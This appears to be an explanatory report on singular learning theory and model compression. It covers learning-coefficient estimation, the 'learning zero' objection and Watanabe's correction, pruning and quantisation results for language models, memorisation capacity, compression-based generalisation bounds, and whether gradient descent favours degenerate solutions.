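On CIFAR-10, an excess loss Δ of 0.001 lowers the estimate by 4.6, so a true λ of 3 would give an estimate of −1.6. The same error is harder to recognise when the estimate stays positive. With λ = 100 and Δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 54, which looks reasonable.

More data makes the problem worse. With a billion examples, nβ is about 48 million, so an excess loss of one millionth lowers λ̂ by 48. Increasing γ keeps the walk near its starting point and limits how far the loss can fall, but it also makes the estimate miss more of the weakly curved directions.

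Training of real networks often stops before the loss reaches a minimum. Bushnaq and colleagues mention transformers trained on modular addition (addition in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock) that have a lower loss when certain parts are removed. They propose replacing the training loss with the behavioural loss, which is always lowest at the trained setting, so λ̂ can't be negative.

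The ordinary learning coefficient counts parameter changes as degeneracy if they leave the training loss the same, even when they change the function the network computes. The behavioural coefficient excludes changes that alter the function, so Bushnaq and colleagues expect it to be at least as high. In Bayesian learning, it describes how hard it is to learn a copy of the trained network from its outputs, whereas the ordinary coefficient describes how hard it is to learn the original task.

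### The exponent at a finite tolerance

The definition of λ takes the loss tolerance ε to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this is unhelpful for a network trained for a finite time, because small differences in its function may be noise that nobody wants to count. They define the exponent at a particular tolerance instead:

λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε)

This is the slope of log V plotted against log ε. If it is 1/2 at some tolerance, reducing ε by 1 per cent there reduces the volume by about 0.5 per cent. The effective parameter count at tolerance ε is

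N_eff(ε) = 2λ(ε)

with the volume measured by the behavioural loss. Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a description of the network that removed all its degeneracy would need N_eff(ε) parameters to capture its behaviour up to noise of size ε.

Their example has one parameter and the loss

L(w) = c²w² + w⁴

with c much smaller than 1. The two terms are equal when w = c, where the loss is 2c⁴. For tolerances far above c⁴, the fourth power dominates, so w can range over about ±ε^(1/4). The volume is then 2ε^(1/4) and the exponent is 1/4. For tolerances far below c⁴, the quadratic term dominates, the volume is 2√ε/c, and the exponent is 1/2. (Bushnaq and colleagues print the crossover as c^(1/4) and the second volume as 2√ε/c², but neither agrees with the loss they start from.)

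The exact exponent follows from solving c²w² + w⁴ = ε for the largest permitted w. Since V = 2w,

λ(ε) = ½ · (c² + w²) / (c² + 2w²)

For c = 0.1, c⁴ is 0.0001.

| Tolerance ε | Largest permitted w | λ(ε) | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.251 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.308 | 0.262 | 0.52 |
| 0.0002 | 0.100 | 0.333 | 0.67 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00995 | 0.495 | 0.99 |

The same parameter therefore counts as half a parameter or a whole one, depending on the tolerance.

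The sampling estimate also depends on a tolerance, because nβ determines how far the loss rises. The estimate averages λ(ε) over tolerances around λ̂/(nβ). For this loss with c = 0.1 and n = 50,000, even a perfect sampler without any pull would return about 0.34, though λ is 1/2. The estimate would approach 1/2 only if nβ were far above 1/c⁴, which is 10,000.

The tolerance may not be small in large networks. On CIFAR-10, λ̂ is 4,621 times the sampled networks' average increase in loss, so an estimate of 1,000 means an average increase of 0.22. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of log 10, or about 2.3. If the sampled networks do no worse than guessing, λ̂ can't exceed 2.3 · 4,621, or about 10,600. For ResNet18, which has about 11 million parameters, an estimate far below half the parameter count is therefore guaranteed on this dataset and is not in itself evidence of exact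 degeneracy.

### The objection from learning zero

The LessWrong forum post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues that λ̂ in practice measures something other than the singularities of singular learning theory (SLT). The post is apparently by Dmitry Vaintrob and appeared by June 2026. An earlier forum comment, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, similarly objected that researchers find interesting quantities by sampling and then assume that an expansion around a singularity explains them.

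The post considers a network with one input, one output and 128 tanh units:

f(x) = a₁ · tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ · tanh(b₁₂₈x)

The network has 256 parameters, its inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the target output is always zero. If all the outgoing weights a are zero, the incoming weights b can take any values without changing the output. That leaves 128 directions that affect the output, so λ can be at most 64. The post claimed that it is exactly 64.

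Not all of these 128 directions matter at a finite tolerance. Any function of x can be written as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, which oscillate more as their index k increases. Because tanh is very smooth, its higher components are tiny. If the incoming weights are at most 1, the squared size of component k falls roughly as e^(−π√k). A component whose squared size is below the tolerance, about 1/n, hardly affects the loss. Since tanh has only odd components, the ones that matter are those with odd k below about (log n/π)².

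For n = 50,000, this leaves about six components. Each adds at most 1/2 to the exponent, so λ̂ is at most about 3. Reaching 64 would take 128 components and, by the same rough calculation, about 10²² examples. The post also predicts that λ̂ grows as the square of log n before it levels off. It reports a sampling experiment that agrees, but warns that sampling at such small tolerances is notoriously hard to get right.

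### The correction to 64

Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student who works on singular learning theory, replied that λ is far lower than 64, and the post's author agreed. Sumio Watanabe had already pointed out the same mistake by email. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, quotes an exact formula from his earlier work with Aoyagi. For H tanh units with one input and one output, and k now the largest whole number not above √H,

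λ = (H + k² + k) / (4k + 2)

With H = 128, k is 11 and λ is 260/46, or about 5.65.

The local learning coefficient λ is 64 where all the outgoing weights are zero but the incoming weights have 128 different nonzero sizes, because each outgoing weight then affects the loss quadratically. Where the incoming weights are also all close to zero, the units compute nearly the same function and λ falls to 5.65. With enough data, a Bayesian learner concentrates on the parameters with the lower λ.

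Watanabe's paper compares training all the weights with training only the outgoing weights while the incoming ones stay at their random starting values. For 128 units, the expected prediction error after n examples is about 5.65/n with full training and 64/n with fixed incoming weights, even though full training adjusts twice as many parameters. For 10,000 units with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the error is at most about 13,737/n with full training and 500,000/n with fixed incoming weights.

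The finite-data objection still applies to the figure of 64/n. For fixed incoming weights, Watanabe's derivation gives an error of approximately

(1/2n) · Σ nν / (nν + 1)

where the ν are the 128 eigenvalues of the matrix of average products between the units' outputs. This is MacKay's count again, divided by 2n. His inputs lie between −1 and 1, where polynomials with a handful of terms approximate all the tanh units very closely, so the units are almost linearly dependent. The smallest eigenvalues are below 10⁻⁵⁰, and the sum reaches 128 only if n exceeds 10⁵⁰. With a million examples, only about ten eigenvalues are large enough to count, so the error is nearer 5/n than 64/n. The large advantage of full training in this one-input example is therefore itself a statement about unlimited data.

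### What survives

According to the post, the correction to λ left the main argument intact. But repeating the rough calculation with the correct values makes the argument much weaker at moderate width. A λ estimate of 5.65 requires at least eleven or twelve components, which begin to matter at a few million examples. For 10,000 units, λ is 50, which requires 100 components and about 10¹⁹ examples. The minimum number of examples grows roughly as the exponential of the fourth root of the width, so the limit is still out of reach for very wide networks of this kind.

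Gerraty accepted that the argument probably works for tanh but doubted that it generalises. In a linear network that multiplies x by a₁b₁ + … + a_Hb_H, λ for learning the zero function is 1/2 at any width, so adding units doesn't increase the amount of data needed. He pointed to results by Aoyagi that suggest the same for some ReLU networks. The author agreed about linear networks. He also concedes in the post that the components of ReLU units, which are not smooth, shrink more slowly, as a power of k, so many more of them matter at realistic amounts of data.

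The two sides disagree mainly about how to interpret the measurement. The post accepts that λ̂ measures the size of the low-loss region at a given tolerance, and that this size is relevant to generalisation, but denies that λ̂ usually describes the geometry at the exact minimum. It makes two exceptions, for symmetric tasks on linear or shallow quadratic networks and for models with around 20 parameters. The deep linear networks used to validate the estimator fall under the first exception, and the 18-parameter model of superposition with six features falls under the second. The best evidence for the sampler therefore comes from cases to which the objection does not apply.

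For other networks, one can test the interpretation by repeating the estimate over a wide range of nβ, since a single estimate can't show whether the exponent is stable or changes with nβ. If the volume follows a single power law, λ̂ stays the same, provided that the sampler has converged and γ is weak enough. In the example with c²w² + w⁴, λ̂ would rise from 1/4 to 1/2 as nβ increases.

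## Compression and description length

The true learning coefficient is unknown for most nonlinear networks, so estimates of it are hard to check. A compressed file is easier to check, because one can count its bits, rebuild the network from it and measure how much performance the network has lost. The file's length measures effective size in bits instead of directions.

### Bits for the model and bits for the data

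Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs of a dataset, and the sender wants to transmit the correct answers. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a model and then the answers, encoded with the model's help. An answer to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a better model shortens the second part. The total length is

(bits for the model) + (bits for the data given the model)

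*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* explains the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that minimises the length of the model's own description plus the length of the data's description given the model. A model that memorises every answer makes the description of the data short, but its own description is long.

The same trade-off determines how precisely to state each parameter. Suppose the loss per example has curvature h along one parameter. A rounding error of δ adds about ½nhδ² to the data part, while stating the parameter to within δ takes log(1/δ) plus a constant. The sum is smallest at δ = 1/√(nh), so each parameter takes about ½·log₂ n bits, or 10 bits for a million examples. This explains the penalty of (d/2)·log n for a model with d parameters and no degeneracy.

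For large language models, the data part makes up most of the message. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes 128 billion bits, or only 0.0085 bits per token. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would save 0.0064 bits per token, so it would shorten the whole message only if the loss rose by less than that. Engineers usually aim instead for the smallest file whose performance stays within a chosen tolerance.

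### Why a compressor gives only an upper bound

A network's shortest description can't be longer than a compressed file plus the program that rebuilds the network from it. Every working compressor therefore gives an upper bound on this length, but none proves a minimum, because a better method may exist. For example, a few lines of code can describe a network whose weights are successive digits of π, but pruning and rounding would ruin that network.

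The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute it for every string, so Morris and colleagues approximate it with practical codes. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proves that transformers have training objectives whose minimisers compress any dataset optimally, up to an additive constant, as the model's resources grow. This result holds in the limit, so it gives no minimum for a particular finite network.

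The symmetries of the architecture allow a small saving without changing the function. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, so the sender and receiver can agree to sort them by their first incoming weight. For 3,072 units this saves log₂(3,072!), or about 31,000 bits. If the token vectors have length 768 and each weight takes 16 bits, the layer takes 75.5 million bits, so the saving is 0.04 per cent.

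### Pruning

Pruning sets some weights to zero, so the file only has to store the remaining weights and their positions. If nine weights in ten are zero, storing the rest at 16 bits each takes 1.6 bits per weight, averaged over all weights, including the zeros. A good code for the positions adds about 0.47 bits per weight, which brings the total to about 2.07.

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun, Denker and Solla introduced in 1989, instead estimates how much each removal would raise the loss. Setting w_i to zero is a move of length |w_i| along one axis, so the quadratic approximation ½vᵀHv gives the weight a saliency of

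½ · H_ii · w_i²

and the method removes the weights with the lowest saliency first.

The ten-parameter network shows the strengths and weaknesses of both. The table uses the behavioural loss with inputs spread evenly over [0,3].

| Parameter | Value | Saliency | Actual loss when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weight of unit 2 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Outgoing weight of unit 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
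| Outgoing weight of unit 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias of unit 3 | −10 | 0 | 48 |

The offset is already zero, so magnitude pruning would start with the outgoing weight of unit 2, which the function needs. Optimal Brain Damage correctly gives the dead unit's outgoing weight a saliency of zero, but it gives the unit's bias a saliency of zero too, and removing that bias alone would make the unit active. The Hessian describes the loss near the trained setting, and removing the bias is a move of length 10, which goes far beyond that region.

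The saliency also ignores interactions between weights. Removing the outgoing weights of units 1 and 2 gives a loss of 3.56, twice the sum of their saliencies. Removing only unit 2's outgoing weight and doubling unit 1's does not increase the loss. Ignoring these interactions is one reason pruning kept more parameters than the behavioural recovery rank in the experiments by Matveev and colleagues.

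Much early work trained the remaining weights further after pruning. In 2015, Song Han and others did this while holding the pruned weights at zero, then added quantisation and Huffman coding, which gives common values shorter bit patterns. In 2019, Frankle and Carbin reported "lottery tickets", sparse subnetworks that can train successfully from their original random weights without the rest of the network. They found these by training the full network, pruning it and resetting the surviving weights to their starting values. Lottery tickets suggest that the full network has many surplus weights, but the file must still store the trained values of the surviving weights.

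### Quantisation

Quantisation keeps every weight but stores each one less precisely. Scalar quantisation, the simplest version, rounds each weight to the nearest of 2^b evenly spaced levels and stores the index of that level in b bits. With 2 bits and a spacing of 0.1, the levels might be −0.2, −0.1, 0 and 0.1. A weight of 0.04 becomes 0, and one of 0.3 becomes 0.1. If the file also stores a 16-bit number for the spacing of each group of 128 weights, it uses 2.125 bits per weight.

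Better methods choose the rounding by its effect on the layer's outputs. Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond 4 bits*, describe the widely used method GPTQ, which approximately minimises the average of

‖(W − Ŵ)x‖²

where Ŵ is the quantised matrix and x runs over the layer's inputs on a small calibration dataset. After rounding some weights, GPTQ adjusts the ones it has not yet rounded to compensate. Errors in directions along which the inputs hardly vary cost almost nothing, so this method exploits low-rank activations even when the weights have full rank.

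Vector quantisation rounds several weights together. If a codebook has 65,536 entries, each a list of eight weights, a 16-bit index can specify an entry, which takes 2 bits per weight plus the storage for the codebook. For normally distributed weights at 2 bits each, the best scalar method has a mean squared error of 11.75 per cent of the variance, and the minimum possible under Shannon's theory is 6.25 per cent. Sukthanker and colleagues measured 8.0 per cent with eight-dimensional codebooks on the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, after a rotation that makes the weights nearly normal.

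Shannon's limit is a lower bound on the number of bits needed to reproduce random weights to within a given squared error. Reproducing the network's function may take far fewer bits, because many changes to the weights leave the function unchanged.

### What current language models tolerate

Sukthanker and colleagues tested three models on question answering (seven tests, mostly multiple-choice) and generation (arithmetic word problems and writing code). Each cell gives the average question-answering score, then the average generation score, without any training after quantisation.

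| Version | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 71.0 / 73.2 | 73.1 / 42.9 | 72.6 / 61.8 |
| 4 bits, best scalar results | 69.3 / 65.8 | 71.8 / 38.0 | 70.3 / 66.2 |
| 2 bits, best scalar results | 29.3 / 0 | 29.0 / 0 | 29.4 / 0 |
| 2 bits, vector, calibrated on web text | 63.3 / 12.2 | 65.1 / 9.6 | 66.0 / 54.0 |
| 2 bits, vector, calibrated on reasoning text | 58.5 / 37.4 | 62.1 / 26.6 | 64.5 / 61.8 |

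Reducing the quantized weights from 16 to 4 bits each lowers question-answering scores by at most 2.3 points. At 2 bits, the scalar methods in the table do no better than guessing, while the vector method still works. Calibrating on reasoning text triples Phi-4-mini's generation score without adding any bits. When a model fails at a given number of bits, the cause may therefore be the compression method rather than too few bits to store what the model has learned.

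Some further training also helps. When Sukthanker and colleagues adjusted only the codebooks of the reasoning-calibrated Phi-4-mini, its score rose from 54.1 to 62.5 on the word problems and from 20.7 to 36.6 on the coding test. Compression still does considerable damage, especially on long answers. On the harder problems of a mathematics test, a 2-bit version of the Qwen model scored 40.5 per cent, against 72.1 for the original, partly because the 2-bit version got stuck in loops. Discouraging repetition raised the scores to 63.4 for the 2-bit version and 77.1 for the original.

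The advertised bit width usually excludes parameters stored at higher precision. In these experiments, the token embeddings and a few other parts stayed at 16 bits. If a tenth of a model's parameters stay at 16 bits and the rest take 2.25, the average is about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Other recent papers measure the damage by perplexity. *Bit-by-Bit* (2026) uses 2-bit weights and extra training, and reaches a perplexity of 11.02 on Wikipedia text with the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2, compared with 7.81 for the original model. *D²Quant* (2026) does without such training and reaches 14.10 with Qwen-3-8B, compared with 20.24 for an earlier method.

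In a two-part code, the rise in perplexity from 7.81 to 11.02 adds log₂(11.02/7.81), or about 0.5 bits per token, to the encoded text, while the weights shrink by about 42 billion bits. The 2-bit model therefore gives the shorter total message for up to about 85 billion tokens of such text, and the original model gives the shorter message for longer texts.

Quantisation shrinks a network by storing its parameters less precisely, without removing any. Removing a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers reduces its size in bits by about a quarter and, even after retraining, lowers its score on word problems by about a third. Quantising it to 4 bits reduces its size by about three-quarters and lowers its generation score by about a tenth. But a network that still works at 4 bits may depend on every parameter, each to a precision of about 16 levels, so a small file alone isn't evidence of few effective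 parameters.

### Imitation is not compression

Distillation trains a smaller network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. The student starts from its own weights and often has a different architecture, so its weights need not resemble the teacher's. Pruning and quantisation, by contrast, derive the compressed network's weights from the trained ones.

If the student's outputs match the teacher's within the tolerance on every relevant input, the size of the student's file is an upper bound on the description length of the teacher's function. If only their test scores are similar, the student may compute a different function, and its size shows only that a smaller network can do well on those tests. Neither result measures how many free directions there are around the teacher's weights.

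The two approaches can overlap. Sukthanker and colleagues trained the codebook with the full-precision model as a teacher, but they kept the assignment of weights to codebook entries fixed. Their method repaired a compressed network rather than training a new one from scratch.

### A code whose length depends on λ

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, construct a two-part code in which degeneracy directly shortens the message. The sender and receiver share an architecture and agree on a finite grid of the probability distributions it can represent, fine enough that every other distribution is within a KL divergence of ε of some grid point. The sender transmits the grid point closest to the best fit. Its code length is

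log ( total parameter volume / volume of settings within ε of the grid point )

so a function that many parameter settings compute gets a short code. A finer grid shortens the data part but lengthens this one, and the best choice makes ε proportional to 1/n. The volume law then gives a redundancy, meaning the excess over the code one would use if one knew the true distribution, of

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

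These are the same leading terms as in the free energy. The proof assumes independent examples, an analytic model that can represent the true distribution, and probabilities that never approach zero. The theorem shows that such a code exists, but using it would require volumes that nobody can compute for a large network.

To connect this with ordinary quantisation, Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument. Uniform rounding divides the parameter space into cubes with sides of length Δ and volume Δ^d. The loss certainly stays within the tolerance if the whole cube around the minimum lies inside the low-loss region. They replace this requirement with the weaker one that the cube's volume be no larger than the region's, so that Δ^d is at most about ε^λ. Since the number of levels is proportional to 1/Δ, this gives

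bits per parameter ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

A cube can have a smaller volume than a region and still not fit inside it. For the loss w₁² with w₂ free, λ = 1/2 and d = 2. If ε = 0.0001, the rule allows a side of ε^(1/4) = 0.1, but the loss at the edge of that cube is 0.05² = 0.0025, 25 times the tolerance. A cube that fits needs a side of at most 0.02. With 999 free directions instead of one, the rule would allow a side of almost 1, while the true limit would still be 0.02. Rounding can use the free directions only by giving them fewer bits than the others, which a uniform grid cannot do because it gives every parameter the same number.

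### The Pythia experiment

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training, using models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they found the critical number of levels, the smallest number at which rounding raised the loss by no more than 0.5, and compared it with the estimated learning coefficient λ̂.

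Checkpoints with a higher λ̂ generally needed more levels. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, straight lines fitted this relation with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. However, the rule concerns the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels. If the rule held exactly, the number of levels would grow exponentially with λ. An exponential can look straight over a short range, so the fits are consistent with the rule but don't confirm it.

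A tolerance of 0.5, which corresponds to a 65 per cent rise in perplexity, is also far from the limit of small ε in which the rule applies. Since log₂(1/0.5) = 1, the rule gives λ/d bits per parameter, which is at most half a bit. Urdshals and colleagues report estimates of λ in the hundreds. For models with millions or billions of parameters, the rule then gives practically zero bits per parameter, so almost all the bits the models need must come from terms it leaves out.

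The estimates couldn't have been much higher. With nβ = 30 and about 50,000 possible tokens, λ̂ can't exceed about 325 unless the sampled networks do worse than random guessing. The same kind of limit applies on CIFAR-10. Urdshals and colleagues list such unrealistically low values among the method's unsolved problems. They use the same settings to compare checkpoints of the same model, hoping that the errors affect all of them similarly.

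Curvature could explain the correlation without any change in degeneracy. Rounding the weights to a spacing of Δ raises the loss by about Δ²/24 times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, as long as the quadratic approximation holds. With the pull of γ = 300 used here, a direction of curvature h adds about h/20 to an ideal sampler's λ̂ if h is well below 10, so in that regime λ̂ is also proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues. Both measurements would then rise whenever the loss became more sharply curved.

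Both also rose during training, and two quantities that rise together often fit a straight line well. Plotting the critical number of levels against the training step gives similar curves. Other forms of compression provide weaker support. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with low-rank factors, models with a higher λ̂ mostly compressed less, but for the largest model the relation flattened late in training. The results of removing random attention heads were too irregular to compare. The experiment is good evidence that λ̂ reflects how sensitive a model is to changes in its weights, but it doesn't show that λ̂ is close to the true λ, or that λ determines how far one can compress these models.

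### Lower bounds from memorised data

A lower bound on a network's description length requires data whose information content is known in advance. There are fewer short descriptions than long strings, so a code can shorten at most about one in 500 strings of a given length by ten bits or more. Therefore, a network that can reproduce a large amount of random data must have a description at least about as long as the data.

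Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on invented biographies and calculated the minimum number of bits needed to answer as accurately as the models did. Morris and colleagues used random token sequences, whose encoded length without a model is known. They measured how much the trained model shortened that encoding, and added data until the reduction stopped growing. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest transformer that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also measured how much random data small transformers stored.

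| Work | Bits per parameter | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | each fact seen 1,000 times |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 1 | each fact seen 100 times |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.51 / 3.83 | 16-bit / 32-bit training |
| Basareh and colleagues | 2.04–2.19 | at least 1,560 facts, all parameters counted |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | slope of a fit across six model widths |

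These figures reflect what training achieved, so better training could raise them. Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated how capacity scales because they trained too briefly and tuned too few settings. They found that the number of facts a model can memorise grows exponentially with the length of its token vectors. But the table of token vectors also grows with the number of facts, because each entity has its own token. For 49,920 facts, the smallest model had vectors of length 19, with about 316,000 parameters in this table and only 4,617 elsewhere. The facts contain about 700,000 bits. If the 4,617 parameters stored all of them, each would have to hold about 150 bits, far more than a 32-bit number can, so most of the information must be in the table.

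The storage measurements are consistent with the quantisation results. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised capacity by only 9 per cent, so nearly all the extra bits were surplus. Allen-Zhu and Li could quantise their models to 8 bits without losing any stored knowledge, but at 4 bits capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. Four bits per parameter are enough to hold the original two bits of knowledge, so the quantisation method must have caused this loss. Some loss is unavoidable when a model filled to capacity is compressed to fewer bits than it stores. For example, a model that has memorised 3.5 bits of random data per parameter can't keep more than 57 per cent of it in a file with 2 bits per parameter.

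These lower bounds apply to networks filled with random data. Ordinary text is partly predictable, and nobody knows how many incompressible facts a given language model has learned. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reasons in the other direction, from a model's factual knowledge to its unknown parameter count, and links the two using a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier work.

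### Does more training data make models harder to compress?

If training on more data puts more information into the weights, rounding them (quantisation) should do more harm. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that the damage from quantisation did increase with the amount of training data, and that it was smaller for larger models trained on the same data. Beyond some point, more training would make the quantised model worse, because the added damage would outweigh the improvement in the unquantised model.

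Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute that training on more data causes higher quantisation error. They measured the error in published checkpoints of models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, the error rose early in training, stayed roughly constant over trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, and jumped when the learning rate fell at the end. They also trained 160-million-parameter models on different amounts of data, from about 10 to 100 billion tokens, and found that the models had similar errors to one another once the learning rate had fallen.

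The controlled comparison makes it hard to treat quantisation error as a simple measure of stored information. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also found that averaging the weights of several related models reduced the error, and their analysis of the loss suggests that flatter minima are part of the explanation. A falling learning rate could also have contributed to the trend in the Pythia models. The amount of data may still matter, because in the smallest models the team trained, with 70 million parameters, the error kept growing with more data even under the better schedule, though more slowly.

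### Generalisation bounds from compressed size

A short description also limits how much a network can have overfitted. Suppose the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, and the n examples are independent. For a network chosen before seeing the data, the probability that its true loss exceeds its training loss by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). At most 2^C networks have descriptions of C bits, so the probability that any of them does so is at most 2^C·e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small number δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

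true loss ≤ training loss + √( (C·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

For 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the last term stays below 0.1 only if the description is at most about 1,440 bits long. An image classifier with 11 million parameters at 2 bits each takes 22 million bits, which gives a term of 12. Since the loss can't exceed 1, this bound is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained such bounds for GPT-2 models of 124 to 849 million parameters by training them with SubLoRA, which restricts a low-rank update to a small random subspace. Training all the parameters of the same architecture gave better performance but a vacuous bound. The smallest SubLoRA model had the worst bound on the loss per token, so a higher parameter count did not mean a weaker bound.

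*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) instead used ordinary LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, quantised to 2, 3 or 4 bits, and a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The simple formula shows why counting tokens instead of documents helps. For 7 billion parameters at 2 bits each, the last term is 0.064 if every token counts as an example, but 2.0, which is vacuous, if the examples are documents of 1,000 tokens. The actual bounds are more complicated because tokens in a text aren't independent and the loss per token isn't limited to 1.

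A fine-tuning update can have a much shorter description. The 13-parameter TinyLoRA update takes 208 bits, and its training set has 7,500 problems. With δ = 0.05, the formula limits the gap between accuracy on those problems and on new ones of the same kind to about 10 percentage points. The bound holds only if the pretrained weights and the code for the update don't depend on the 7,500 problems. If the pretrained model had already seen some of them, the 208 bits would not account for everything the model had learned from them.

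## Why training tends to end at degenerate solutions

Many trained networks compress well for their size, and curvature and λ̂ both suggest that they depend on fewer directions than they have parameters. The usual training loss measures only how well a network fits the data, so something else must produce this surplus. The best-known explanation is an argument about volume:

1. Degenerate solutions occupy more of the low-loss region of parameter space than other solutions.
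2. Training reaches solutions roughly in proportion to their volume, or has some other bias in the same direction.
3. Trained networks therefore have a small effective size whenever the data allow one.
4. Networks with a small effective size generalise better, meaning that they do better on new data.

### Volume at a realistic tolerance

It follows from the definition of λ that a more degenerate solution, which has a lower λ, occupies more volume when the tolerance ε is small enough. If one solution has λ = 40 and another has λ = 50, making ε ten times smaller makes the first volume 10⁴⁰ times smaller and the second 10⁵⁰ times smaller, so the first is eventually larger even if it starts out smaller.

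At a fixed tolerance ε, a less degenerate solution can occupy more volume than a more degenerate one if its curvature is low enough. Suppose the first solution has 80 directions of curvature 1 and 20 free directions of width 1, and the second has curvature 0.01 in all 100 directions. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the second occupies about 10³¹ times as much volume as the first. The first overtakes it only when ε falls just below 10⁻⁹.

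Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) argue in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that λ matters more than curvature, and they are right in the limit of infinite data. But *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* objects that with finite data, the limiting formula's errors may grow exponentially with something like the number of parameters. Watanabe's *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) also acknowledges that even a huge dataset is far from infinite for a deep network.

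The solutions may also differ in how well they fit. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet describes a loss with several minima, where the lower ones depend on more parameters. The table shows which minimum a Bayesian learner prefers, using illustrative losses and the free-energy formula without its constants.

| Curved directions | λ | Loss at the minimum | Preferred for |
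|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.01 | up to about 320 examples |
| 9 | 4.5 | 0.001 | about 320 to 4,200 examples |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | more than about 4,200 examples |

If the solutions fitted equally well, more data would instead strengthen the preference for the one with the lowest λ.

### Gradient descent and Bayesian sampling

The table shows what happens as the number of examples grows, but a network usually trains on a fixed dataset for a growing number of steps. Murfet says no theorem justifies applying the Bayesian result to training time.

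The volume argument would apply directly if training picked at random among the parameter settings that fit the data. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) believes that training roughly does this, if we consider only settings fairly close to the origin. He co-wrote a 2020 experimental comparison whose title describes stochastic gradient descent as "almost" a Bayesian sampler.

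Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, offer a theory of the "almost". They treat late training as diffusion, in which the weights wander through the low-loss region like a particle through porous rock. The distance travelled after t steps grows as

t^(d_s/2λ)

where d_s, the spectral dimension, describes how quickly the walk spreads through the space available to it. If the walk settles into a steady state, the probability of finding the weights at a setting with loss L is proportional to

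e^(−γL/D), with D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

Here γ is a constant and ξ is the length scale at which one averages over the details of the loss. D acts as a temperature, since a higher D makes the walk less sensitive to differences in loss. The Bayesian posterior has the same exponential form, so the theory gives a way to convert one distribution into the other.

To test this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical small networks to separate two crescents of points in a plane. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share with its share under Langevin sampling, the method also used to estimate λ. Gradient descent favoured one cluster more strongly than the sampler did. After the conversion with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions almost agreed, with a KL divergence of 0.009. But they chose the ξ that made the theory best fit the observed solutions, so the close agreement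 is weaker evidence than it looks. The theory also assumes large batches and doesn't cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, variants of which are used to train most language models.

The same paper measured how fast the weights move in larger models, which bears on whether a single run can explore much volume. In an ordinary random walk, taking a thousand times as many steps leads about 32 times as far. For three small language models, the fitted exponents of 0.32 to 0.49 imply a factor of about 9 to 30. For ResNet18 the exponent was 0.004, so a thousand times as many steps would move the weights only 3 per cent further. A run that hardly moves can't sample the low-loss region, but volume could still matter across runs if different starting points lead to large regions more often than to small ones.

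The conversion is also unusable for ResNet18. With the measured values λ̂ = 72.05 and d_s = 0.57, the exponent in D is about −251, so doubling ξ makes the temperature about 10⁷⁵ times smaller.

Gradient descent and sampling differ even in a network with two parameters. If the network computes w₁w₂x and the target is zero, then x = 1 gives the cross-shaped loss w₁²w₂² again. The centre of the cross is the most degenerate point because it has a higher multiplicity than the arms. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so a run stops on one of the arms, and its starting point determines how far from the centre it stops.

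| Method, with both parameters between −1 and 1 | Share ending with both parameters below 0.1 in size |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent from random starting points | 3.5% |
| Random choice among settings with loss below 10⁻⁴ | 18% |
| Random choice among settings with loss below 10⁻⁸ | 55% |

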